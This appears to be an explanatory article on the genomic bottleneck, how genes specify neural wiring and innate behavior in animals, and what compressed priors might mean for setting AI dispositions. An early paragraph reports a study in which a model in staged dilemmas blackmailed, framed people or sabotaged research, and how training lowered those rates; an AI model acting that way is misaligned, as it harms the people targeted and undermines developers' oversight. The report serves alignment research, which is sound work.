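# The Genomic Bottleneck and the Specification of Behavior through Compressed Priors

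## The genomic bottleneck and the arithmetic behind it

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between the small amount of information a genome can hold and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in the brain it builds. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) introduced the term in *A critique of pure learning* to help explain how young animals can do so much before they have had time to learn it. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Most of what prepares a spider for its first hunt must come from its genome, but in animals with large brains the genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram.

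Developers who want an AI system to be honest, or to not interfere with human oversight, now try to achieve this mainly by choosing its training data. The spider raises the question of whether a developer could instead write a short specification, fix it before learning begins, and have the system's dispositions develop from it.

### How developers set dispositions now

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another. Artificial neural networks loosely imitate this arrangement, with units in place of neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A fully connected network of N units has about N² weights, plus one threshold per unit. Training adjusts these numbers, usually from a random start, until the network's outputs score well on some measure.

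In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced highly rewarded answers. Anthropic guides these later rounds for its Claude models with the principles in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). When it published the document, Anthropic explained that Claude models use it to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. The company also warned of a gap between its intentions and the resulting behavior.

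The choice of training data matters a good deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed a model in staged dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, framing someone or sabotaging research. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to do such things lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers suspect that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on its "pretraining prior", the expectations about AI characters it learned from text, including science fiction.

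A prior is what a learner brings to the data before seeing them. A compressed prior is a short specification, fixed before a system learns, that shapes what the system does at the start or what it comes to learn. What a network learns in pretraining is a prior relative to fine-tuning, but not a compressed one, because it comes from a vast amount of text and nobody wrote it down. Claude's constitution is short, at a little over eighty pages, but it is not a compressed prior either, because it acts through training data on a network that has already absorbed human concepts.

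Priors matter because data seldom determine what a learner concludes. Zador illustrates this by asking what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that can only use straight lines answers 10, but one that can use fourth-degree polynomials may answer 42, for instance with 2x + (4/3)(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4), which also fits all four numbers perfectly. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well.

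A prior might install dispositions or values. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Mice, for example, react defensively when a dark shape looms overhead, and they can do this without any idea of a hawk. A value is something a system pursues or protects for its own sake, in terms of its own concepts, so a system that valued honesty would need some concept of honesty.

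### Zador's argument from young animals

Zador begins with how few labeled examples children receive. One network that answered questions about images had trained on more than 10 million of them. An infant would need a labeled answer every few seconds, day and night, for a year to receive as many. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have some powerful way of learning from unlabeled experience. Zador accepts that they may, but points out that some animals can function within their first day, which is only about 10⁵ seconds long. Even an excellent learning algorithm would have little data to work with in that time.

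Early competence alone does not prove that a behavior is innate. A squirrel that jumps from tree to tree, for example, has had months of practice. Fostering experiments better separate inheritance from experience. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and when mothers of one species rear pups of the other, the pups still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This burrowing is innate, meaning that it develops reliably without the experience an animal would need to learn it. An innate behavior can appear after birth and can still change.

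Most behavior draws on both sources. Young rats form place cells, neurons that become active at a particular spot, the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map that these cells make depends on where the rat happens to be. Zador describes two nested processes, an outer loop of evolution that shapes what the animal starts with and an inner loop of learning within one lifetime. Suppose one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally able, the first will win, because more of its young survive that month. Learning pays when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow, as when each generation has to find its own fruit trees. (Zador also doubted that scaling up existing methods would give machines the competence of a mouse, but the argument about animals does not depend on that forecast.)

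### The count

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, so each position can hold at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has roughly 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides and can therefore hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds this up to about 1 gigabyte, or an hour or so of streaming video.

The human brain has some 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, so about 10¹⁴ connections. Imagine a register that goes through the neurons one at a time and names every target of each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 36.5 bits, or 37 in whole bits. The register then comes to 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 460 terabytes. Dividing by the capacity of the genome gives

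(3.7 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 617,000.

A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too large for the genome, even if every nucleotide encoded only wiring. Zador gives the shortfall as "at least six orders of magnitude". The figures here give slightly less, 5.8 orders, but they assume 10³ synapses per neuron, which is a low estimate.

Other estimates are similar. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, considered only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons, and arrived at 5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Alexei Koulakov, a co-author of that paper, gave a 400,000-fold figure in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. The physicist De Domenico got a larger number in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) by using standard 64-bit codes to identify neurons.

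| Estimate | What the list covers | Size of the list | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | Whole brain, 37 bits per connection | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits | About 600,000-fold |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Cortex | At least 10¹⁵ bits | 5 to 6 orders of magnitude |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Cortex | 280 terabytes (2.2 × 10¹⁵ bits) | 400,000-fold |
| De Domenico | Whole brain, 64-bit codes | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits | About 2 million-fold |

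The choice of code makes little difference. The order in which a register lists a neuron's targets carries no information, so a more efficient code could use about 28 bits per connection. The gap would still exceed 400,000-fold, and recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits and widen the gap again.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and individuals of an inbred strain share largely the same wiring. Its genome has about 10⁸ base pairs, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. As Shuvaev and colleagues point out, a complete table of 302 × 302 possible connections needs only about 9 × 10⁴ bits, not counting connection strengths. The genome could hold that table some two thousand times over, though this does not show that it contains one. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, while the human brain has some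 300 million times as many neurons.

### What follows from the count

A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits can take at most 2^(6 × 10⁹) different forms, so it can specify at most that many brains and cannot specify almost all of the possible wiring diagrams for 10¹¹ neurons. Any brain that grows from a genome of this size must therefore either be regular enough to have a much shorter description than a full list of its connections, or owe a good part of its detail to chance and experience.

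The genomic bottleneck does not imply that any particular behavior is learned, because the circuit behind that behavior may need only a short description. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size, even if real wiring rules are more elaborate. A complete list of connections would also not fully explain behavior. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes running a fly's measured wiring, without training, in a simulated body. It traces the failures to things a wiring diagram lacks, including an electrical synapse. How much function follows from wiring alone remains an open question.

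The figure of 6 × 10⁹ bits is also an upper limit, and the genome may use much less than that for the brain. The same DNA has to specify the liver and bones, and some of it has no function. The limit varies between species. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. Even a human genome that long would be too small to hold a list of the brain's wiring, by a factor of about 15,000.

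### A genome without a blueprint

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue against calling the genome a blueprint, a common description that both Zador and De Domenico use loosely for wiring rules. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but nothing in a genome corresponds to a part of the body in that way. A blueprint also leaves out how to build the object and fixes the result in detail, whereas genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in effectively identical conditions. "Program" has a similar fault, since it suggests explicit steps in a set order. "Recipe" is closer, because a baker relies on chemistry that isn't explained in the recipe, but Mitchell and Cheney find it too vague to build a theory on.

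They propose that the genome is a compressed generative model, meaning a compact encoding from which a suitable process can produce new members of a class. They compare it mainly to a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses its input, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow middle layer into a small set of numbers called latent variables. The decoder expands such numbers into a picture of a horse that need not match any of the originals. In their analogy, evolution encodes the latent variables over many generations, the DNA sequence holds them, and the developing embryo decodes them.

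On this account, DNA directly encodes only how readily molecules bind to one another. Those affinities influence which genes are active in which cells. Active genes produce proteins, some of which regulate other genes, and as cells divide into different types, they use different parts of the same DNA sequence. The embryo thus builds the machinery that decodes its DNA as it develops, starting from proteins already in the egg. Protein folding, cell adhesion and membrane tension follow from physics, so the genome does not need to encode them.

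This explains how so few bits can be enough. They guide a cell that already works, and physical processes do much of the building, so the bits do not have to describe an animal from scratch. The trade-off is less precision. As De Domenico observes, generative rules do not uniquely determine the wiring, because developmental noise and the environment also affect it.

It also means that a trait can rarely be traced to a single place in the genome. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits. Breeders can still shift one trait without changing the averages of the others. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to image generators that let a user change the age of a face without altering the glasses.

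Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to an autoencoder without claiming that it literally is one, and they point out a large difference. A machine-learning model usually starts from random weights and learns its own compressed code, while an animal inherits a code that selection has already shaped. They also leave open how much self-organizing cells do on their own. The answer matters to anyone hoping to copy this arrangement in software, because an engineer has no embryo to rely on and must supply the decoder too.

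### The limit as a possible advantage

Zador suggests that the small size of the genome may help as well as hinder. In machine learning, a regularizer is a constraint or penalty that steers a learner toward simpler solutions, like the restriction to straight lines in the number puzzle. Without one, a flexible learner may overfit, fitting accidental details of its examples and doing badly on new cases. A genome too small to store any one solution in detail might similarly retain only wiring rules general enough to be useful in many circumstances.

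Zador offers two observations in support, though neither is strong evidence. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, as one would expect if a generic rule produced both. And because the lungfish genome is much longer than the human one, the modest length of ours might be "a feature rather than a bug". But selection could keep genomes short for reasons unrelated to behavior, such as the resources needed to copy DNA, and a very long genome may consist largely of repeated sequence that adds little information.

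Nobody can rerun evolution with a larger genome, so researchers have tested the hypothesis in artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues had a small network generate the weights of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that weights generated this way vary along fewer dimensions than directly trained weights, and interprets this as a regularizing effect. But the hypothesis requires better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which simpler weights do not guarantee.

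## How genomes specify behavior in animals

A genome too small to list a brain's connections can still determine many of them if neurons connect according to their type. A single rule about which types connect can specify thousands of individual connections. Embryos seem to wire their brains in roughly this way. Genes set each neuron's type, the type determines which surface molecules the neuron carries, and those molecules influence which neurons connect.

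### From genes to connections

Types of neuron differ mainly in which genes are active. Transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA, turn these genes up or down. A cell's ancestry and the chemical signals around it determine which transcription factors it makes, and the combination gives the cell its identity. If each factor is either present or absent, b factors can label 2ᵇ neurons, so nine are enough to give each of the roundworm's 302 neurons its own label. Barabási and Barabási (2020) start from this calculation in *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*, but they expect real animals to use more factors than the minimum because spare ones protect against errors.

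Transcription factors also control which proteins a neuron puts on its surface. Some of these proteins steer its axon, the long fiber that carries its signals to other cells. Others bind to partner proteins on a neighboring neuron and help start a synapse. Contact alone is not enough to form a synapse, since some pairs of neurons touch but never connect.

The neurobiologist Roger Sperry arrived at this idea before anyone knew what the molecules were. In the 1940s he cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, which can regrow them, and turned the eyes upside down. A frog with a rotated eye would strike downward at a fly above it. It never learned to correct this, as it should have if experience guided the new connections. The fibers from each part of the retina had grown back to their original targets in the brain, even though these connections were now useless to the frog. Sperry concluded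 that nerve fibers and their targets carry matching chemical labels. He called this chemoaffinity and described it most famously in a 1963 paper.

A gradient of a molecule can mark position, so chemoaffinity does not require a different molecule for every cell. In the 1990s biologists identified molecules that provide much of this positional information in the visual system. Axons from different parts of the retina carry different amounts of proteins called Eph receptors, and the area they grow into contains a gradient of ephrins, which bind to those receptors and can repel the axon. Axons with more receptors stop where there is less ephrin, so those with fewer grow further in. In this way a handful of genes can lay out a coarse map for many cells, and electrical activity later sharpens it.

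Surface proteins can also match neurons with particular partners. Hong, Mosca and Luo (2012) studied the fruit fly's olfactory system and found that certain pairs of neurons that normally connect both have high levels of the same teneurin protein. When they altered those levels, neurons connected to the wrong partners, which is stronger evidence that the proteins guide wiring than a correlation alone would be.

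### The Genetic Connectome Model

Each neuron could in principle store the label of every neuron it connects to, but Barabási and Barabási calculate that doing so with transcription factors would require nearly 60% of those in the roundworm. A fruit fly would need almost three times as many as biologists have documented in it. Barabási and Barabási propose that wiring rules apply to groups of neurons instead. Each rule allows any neuron with one pattern of gene activity to connect to any neuron with another specific pattern. A rule might work through a pair of matching surface proteins, or through a supporting cell that brings the right neurons together.

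The Genetic Connectome Model expresses this as a product of matrices:

W = X O Xᵀ

X has a row for each neuron and a column for each gene, with a 1 wherever that gene is active in that neuron. O describes how genes interact, with a 1 in row a and column b if a neuron with gene a active can send a connection to a neuron with gene b active. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. W is the resulting wiring. Neuron i connects to neuron j if the entry in row i and column j of W is above zero.

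Two genes are enough to give four neurons different labels, as Barabási and Czégel (2021) note in *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*. Suppose that gene 1 is active in neuron A, gene 2 in neuron B, both in C and neither in D. Suppose also that there is only one rule, under which the protein from gene 1 on a sending neuron binds to the protein from gene 2 on a receiving neuron. O then contains a single 1, in row 1 and column 2, and the multiplication gives this wiring:

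| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gene 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (gene 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (both genes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D (neither gene) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons A and C, which have gene 1, connect to neurons B and C, which have gene 2. (This means C connects to itself, which a more realistic model could forbid.) If a mutation silenced gene 2 only in C, C would lose both its incoming connections, but A and C would still connect to B.

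The saving is negligible with four neurons but grows quickly. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, W has a million entries, while X and O together have 20,400. The genome has to store even less than that, since X arises during development and is not stored neuron by neuron.

Such savings reduce precision. In Barabási and Barabási's example of eight neurons and three genes, a rule that depends on all three genes in both the sender and the receiver creates one connection. A rule that ignores one of those six conditions creates two connections, and one that ignores three creates eight. Rules can therefore describe regular networks very briefly. Barabási and Czégel show that four rules can wire a five-layer network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For an irregular network, the rules might be no shorter than a list of its connections.

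### Looking for the rules in real connectomes

If wiring rules apply to groups of neurons, each rule should connect every neuron in one group to every neuron in another, a pattern called a biclique. Barabási and Barabási searched for bicliques in a roundworm connectome of 279 neurons and 3,503 connections, and in 1,000 shuffled versions that kept the number of connections at each neuron the same. The real connectome had 173 bicliques in which three neurons all connect to the same six, while the shuffled versions averaged about one. Of the 182 biclique sizes in the worm, 98 were more common than expected by chance, and 94.6% of the worm's connections belonged to at least one biclique of those sizes. The researchers also found an excess of large bicliques in two other species, and the neurons within many bicliques had similar gene activity.

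The pattern fits the model, but other processes could produce some of it. Neurons that run side by side in the same nerve bundle have the same potential partners, and shuffling the links ignores where neurons lie. Kovács and both Barabásis addressed this in a companion paper, *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system* (2020), by considering only pairs of neurons that touch. They inferred the rules from the known wiring and gene activity, which amounts to solving for O given W and X. They focused on gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. In roundworms, these are built from proteins called innexins. They inferred 19 interactions between innexins, five of which already had experimental support.

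Mu Qiao extended this approach to mammals in *Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling* (2024). Qiao's model learns compact summaries of gene activity in the sending and receiving neurons and matches them, much as a recommendation system matches viewers to films. It reproduced known patterns of connection between cell types in the mouse retina and identified genes involved in cell adhesion. Both methods yield only candidate rules, because a gene can be active in two connected cell types for reasons unrelated to their connection. Each candidate still needs the kind of experiment that Hong and colleagues did with teneurins.

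### Mice that dig their parents' burrows

Deer mice burrow in the way typical of their species even when raised by foster parents. Zador uses this as an example of innate behavior, and it is also among the best cases for connecting behavior to particular stretches of DNA. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface and lets it escape from predators such as snakes. Its sister species *P. maniculatus*, the deer mouse proper, digs one short tunnel.

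Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, tested laboratory mice of two species that had never touched sand. They put each mouse alone in an enclosure with about 700 kilograms of packed sand for two nights, then filled the burrow with foam and measured the cast. Both species dug the burrows typical of their wild relatives, and only the oldfield mice made escape tunnels. Burrowing still varies with the surroundings. In the wild, oldfield mice dug burrows of similar length at eight sites but made them shallower where the soil contained more silt.

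The researchers then crossed the two species. First-generation hybrids dug like oldfield mice. The researchers mated these hybrids back to deer mice, and 36 of the 272 offspring, about one in eight, dug entrance tunnels as long as those of oldfield mice. That is the proportion expected if a long tunnel requires the oldfield versions of three genes and an offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting each. Genetic mapping pointed to three regions that affect tunnel length, each adding about 3 centimeters, and to a separate region that affects whether a mouse digs an escape tunnel. But the three length regions together explained only about 15% of the variation between mice, and each may contain several relevant genes.

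Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, tested whether pups learn any of their burrowing behavior from their parents. They swapped 18 deer mouse pups and 16 oldfield mouse pups between the species one or two days after birth, then tested each pup once, alone, when it was 19 to 31 days old. Eight of the 16 fostered oldfield mice dug escape tunnels, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. None of the fostered deer mice did. Fostered deer mice also began digging complete burrows no earlier than usual, at 27 days, whereas oldfield mice can start at 17. Strength does not explain why oldfield mice start earlier, since their young are smaller than young deer mice and ran less on a wheel.

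With groups this small, Metz and colleagues could have missed a modest effect of fostering. They also note that fostering after birth cannot rule out influences in the womb. However, their hybrids all had deer mouse mothers, and 10 of 11 dug complete burrows at ages when none of 16 deer mice did, so an oldfield womb is evidently not necessary for early digging.

In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) used repeated breeding to move one stretch of oldfield DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome, into mice that were otherwise deer mice. Average burrow length rose from 11.0 to 13.6 centimeters. The team then filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Mice with the oldfield DNA kicked loose sand out with their hind legs more often. These kicks made up 7.6% of their digging movements, compared with 4.2% in siblings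 without it and about 30% in pure oldfield mice. The mice with the added DNA did not start digging sooner or spend more time digging.

The two species also differ in their drive to dig, but this piece of DNA did not measurably affect that drive. Inherited differences can therefore alter one component of a complex behavior without changing others. How the DNA has this effect remains unknown. The stretch is 12 million base pairs long. The researchers suggest circuits in the spinal cord as a likely place to look, but they have not shown that the wiring there differs.

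### Fish that develop without neural activity

Fostering removes only one kind of experience. A fostered pup still moves, feels and smells, and its neurons fire long before it digs. Many neuroscientists have thought that genes provide only a rough initial network, which neural activity then organizes into working circuits. They have good reason to think so, because in cats and primates, competition between signals from the two eyes shapes the visual cortex, and depriving young animals of sensory input causes lasting abnormalities.

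In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024), Dániel Barabási and colleagues tested whether a simple behavior in zebrafish needs visual experience or neural activity to develop. Zebrafish larvae swim in the direction of a pattern moving beneath them, which helps them hold their place in a current. Larvae raised in darkness did this normally, so they did not need visual experience. The researchers then raised other larvae in tricaine, an anesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire. After the drug was washed out, these fish could swim and followed the moving pattern with 75 to 90% accuracy. Brain imaging indicated that their neurons already had the usual preferences for particular directions of motion when activity began.

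Blocking neural activity with tricaine is a much more demanding test than raising an animal alone, because almost any experience would act through that activity. Tricaine still lets cells exchange chemical signals, however, and the fish needed a normal chemical environment to develop at all. A larval zebrafish also has a far smaller brain than a cat, and following a moving pattern is a simple response, so the result is compatible with a large role for activity in the mammalian cortex.

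### Circuits for liking and avoiding smells

Mammals respond innately to some odors, such as those of predators. Each sensory neuron in the nose makes one type of odor receptor and sends its axon to a fixed spot in the olfactory bulb. From there, signals travel to several areas, including the posterolateral cortical amygdala, a small region that mice need for innate responses to odors. Axons from a given spot in the bulb end at predictable places in this region, whereas in the main olfactory cortex they spread out without an obvious order.

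In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave neurons in the cortical amygdala a light-sensitive protein and switched on a light whenever a mouse entered one quarter of an arena. Mice avoided that quarter if the light activated neurons at the front of the region and sought it out if the light activated neurons at the back. The front sends more of its axons to the medial amygdala, an area involved in defensive behavior, and the back sends more to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward.

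When the researchers silenced the neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, mice were no longer attracted to 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses, but still avoided trimethylthiazoline, a component of fox odor. Silencing the neurons that project to the medial amygdala weakened avoidance of the fox odor but did not affect attraction to the rose smell.

The recordings did not show attractive odors activating one pathway and repellent odors the other. Howe and colleagues monitored 345 neurons in 13 mice and could tell from their combined activity which odor a mouse was smelling, but they found no sign that neurons responded according to whether an odor was attractive or repellent. When they labeled neurons that had responded to fox odor and later reactivated only those at the back of the region, the mice approached. An odor's appeal may depend on the balance between the two pathways,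 or it may emerge over time as a mouse moves around. The mice in the recordings could not move freely because their heads were fixed in place.

The link from genes to these circuits is also incomplete. Two broad types of neuron, distinguished by which of two transporter genes they express, are concentrated at opposite ends of the region. Activating one type caused avoidance, but silencing it did not stop mice from avoiding fox odor. A neuron's axon target predicted its role better than these gene markers did. The experiments tested whether neurons were needed for the responses to only one attractive and one repellent odor. They also used mice whose circuits had already developed, so they show more about how an innate response works than about how it forms.

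### Cell types in the hypothalamus

Evolution might also alter behavior by changing how many neurons of a given type an animal has, which could take less genetic change than a new pattern of connections. In *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in neuron number between oldfield mice and deer mice. The preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus, contains neurons involved in mating, parenting, sleep and body temperature. Oldfield mice form lasting pairs and both parents care for the young, whereas deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers provide little care.

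The researchers measured gene activity in 52,121 neurons from 24 mice and sorted the neurons into 53 groups. Most groups were about equally common in deer mice and oldfield mice, but four were not. One group that makes the signaling molecule galanin was 1.6 times as common in oldfield mice. Activating similar neurons makes male laboratory mice groom pups. Vasopressin neurons and oxytocin neurons were each about 1.6 times as common in deer mice. Earlier work from the same laboratory found that higher activity of the vasopressin gene accounts for some of the difference in how much parents build nests.

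For this initial search, Chen and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold that accepts up to 30% false discoveries. They then confirmed the differences in vasopressin and oxytocin neurons by counting the cells under a microscope. The galanin result met a stricter threshold, but they did not count galanin neurons this way. It is also only an association between two species that differ in many ways. Changing the number of galanin neurons in one species and observing its parenting would be a better test.

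In *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development*, Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues (2025) followed part of the hypothalamus in laboratory mice from before birth to adulthood. Nearly all of its 147 types of neuron were already distinct at embryonic day 16, a few days before birth, but they matured at different rates. Neurons involved in social behavior tended to mature late, with large changes around weaning and puberty.

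The researchers then examined mice with particular senses missing or altered. Darkness, a faulty sense of touch and loss of the main sense of smell made little or no difference to these neurons. Loss of the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, had a large effect. At ten days old, most of the neuron types in these mice lagged in development, and their gene activity resembled that of newborns. By adulthood they had mostly caught up, though small differences remained.

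Adult mice without a working vomeronasal organ behave abnormally in mating and aggression, but they also cannot detect the pheromones that normally guide such behavior, so it isn't clear whether the early delay in neuron maturation contributes. The delay still matters for what it means to call a circuit genetic. The right types of neuron form in this region without pheromones, but they mature on time only if the mouse has pheromones, or at least a working organ to sense them.

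### Lehrman's objection

The psychologist Daniel Lehrman would probably have expected a result like this. In *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953), he argued that calling a behavior innate explains nothing about how it develops and discourages people from studying the process. Lorenz, a founder of the biological study of animal behavior, had treated instincts as inherited units that mature on their own. But if an animal raised alone still performs a behavior, that shows only that the behavior can develop without whatever the isolation removed.

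Lehrman's main example was pecking in chicks, which peck at small objects soon after hatching and without training. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through windows in their eggshells. At about three days, the embryo's head rests on its chest, and each heartbeat lifts it slightly. A day or so later, the head starts to bend actively when touched. By eight or nine days, the beak opens and closes as the head nods, and soon after that, fluid entering the beak makes the embryo swallow. Pecking combines a lunge of the head, an opening of the beak and a swallow, so a chick isolated at hatching has already been making these movements for over a week. Lehrman suggested that the heartbeat might help to train the first head movements.

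Experiments have not supported that last suggestion. In 1966 the embryologist Viktor Hamburger and colleagues cut off sensory input to the part of a chick embryo's spinal cord that controls its legs, and the legs kept moving much as before. Early movements can evidently start within the nervous system. The zebrafish result supports the same conclusion, since those fish could swim without having practiced any movement.

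Lehrman's wider point, that an animal may depend on experience nobody thought to remove, has held up better. Mallard ducklings, for example, prefer the call of a mallard mother even if they hatch in an incubator, but the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that they hear their own calls while still in the egg. When he muted embryos and kept them away from the sounds of others, they no longer reliably chose a mallard's call over a chicken's. Pheromones seem to play a similar hidden role in the timing of the mouse hypothalamus.

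A claim that a behavior is innate should specify which experience it can develop without. Burrowing develops without parental example or practice with sand, and the zebrafish's response to motion develops without neural firing. To explain how these behaviors do develop, a biologist also needs to trace the chain of causes from gene activity to surface molecules to circuits.

Lehrman's objection also doesn't rule out attributing differences between animals to genes. When two species raised in the same cages still dig different burrows, the difference is largely genetic, even though every burrow also depends on much besides genes. Breeding experiments support this kind of claim, which is useful to a designer because it identifies something that can be changed to alter the behavior.

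### Where direct genetic wiring is well supported

The evidence that genomes specify behavior is strongest for basic movements and simple responses to what an animal senses. The clearest case is swimming toward a moving pattern, which still appeared after an experiment blocked neural firing during development. The next clearest is approaching or avoiding particular odors. Researchers have identified pathways that mice need for these responses, but they know less about how those pathways form.

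There is also good evidence that genes influence how readily an animal performs an action and which movements it uses, as with the deer mice that kick more sand. The breeding experiments establish the genetic cause, but the circuits involved are still unknown. The evidence on cell numbers in parental care is more tentative because it comes mostly from comparing two species.

In the mammalian cases, no one has yet traced a behavior all the way from a gene through a surface molecule and a circuit. The trigger in each case is a moving pattern, a chemical or the feel of sand, which the animal detects with receptors whose position and type are much the same in every member of the species, so a wiring rule has something fixed to connect to. A young bird that follows its mother, by contrast, has to learn what she looks like, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent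 her.

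## What to build in, from fixed responses to rewards and learning rules

A duckling's genome can give it a tendency to follow a large moving object soon after hatching and the ability to remember what that object looked like, so the genome does not have to describe the duckling's mother. A designer of artificial systems also has to decide which parts of a behavior to specify and which to leave to experience. A short prior can specify a response to a particular stimulus, a structure that experience fills in, a reward that trains behavior, or a learning rule. These options take different amounts of information to specify, and they fail in different ways.

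### Fixed responses

A fixed response needs a detector for some stimulus and a connection from the detector to an action. Examples are a mouse fleeing from an expanding dark shape overhead and a robot vacuum cleaner backing away when a sensor underneath it stops detecting the floor. The robot's rule takes a few lines of code. Neither needs practice, which matters when one mistake could kill the mouse or break the robot.

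Anything that triggers the detector also triggers the response. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. A detector can also become a worse guide when the environment changes. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of caribou, which migrate according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate according to day length. A fixed response includes no measure of success, so experience cannot correct it. Sperry's frogs, which never stopped striking in the wrong direction, had the same problem.

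### Scaffolds

A scaffold fixes the form of what a system will learn and leaves the content open. Place cells in the hippocampus are an example. In 2010, two research groups published recordings from rat pups leaving the nest for the first time, at about 16 days old. Some hippocampal cells already fired only at particular spots, and other cells already signaled which way the head was facing. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points and may help a rat track distance, matured some days later. Zador notes that place cells form a new map in each new environment. The genome therefore only has to provide cells that readily become tied to places.

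Convolutional networks, which engineers use to recognize images, have a similar division between form and content. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 32 × 32 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes about a million. The designer assumes that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and leaves training to determine what the filter detects. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, those assumptions would be false and the network would lose most of its advantage.

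A more basic limitation, for someone who wants to build in a disposition, is that scaffolds make some things easier to learn without determining what the system will do with what it learns. A map of a maze, for example, is as useful for avoiding the cheese as for reaching it.

### Rewards and drives

A reward is a number that measures how well a learning system is doing. With reinforcement learning, a designer can specify what counts as success without knowing how to achieve it. Chen and Macosko mention the chess program AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and developed superhuman strategies from that signal.

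The rules of chess define a win exactly, so a reward for winning takes almost no information to specify. Nobody gives an animal a score, so its brain has to compute rewards from what it can sense. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examines how the mouse brain does this for social contact. The researchers housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with former cagemates. The longer the mice had been alone, the more they interacted afterward, and an hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. In the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, one group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company, while another group did the opposite.

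The researchers then used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that had been living in groups. These mice sought more contact and avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. A drive like this makes isolation unpleasant without specifying how to find other mice. Relief can then reinforce whatever behavior ended the isolation.

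Genes can also adjust the strength of the drive. All six strains of mice that Liu and colleagues tested sought more contact after isolation, but by very different amounts. In the two strains they compared more closely, the numbers of isolation neurons were similar, but these neurons were more active in the more sensitive strain.

Mice need touch to register that they have company. Touch is a convenient signal for a built-in drive because its receptors are in the skin and do not depend on anything the mouse has learned. It is only a stand-in for company, but a fairly reliable one in a mouse's normal surroundings.

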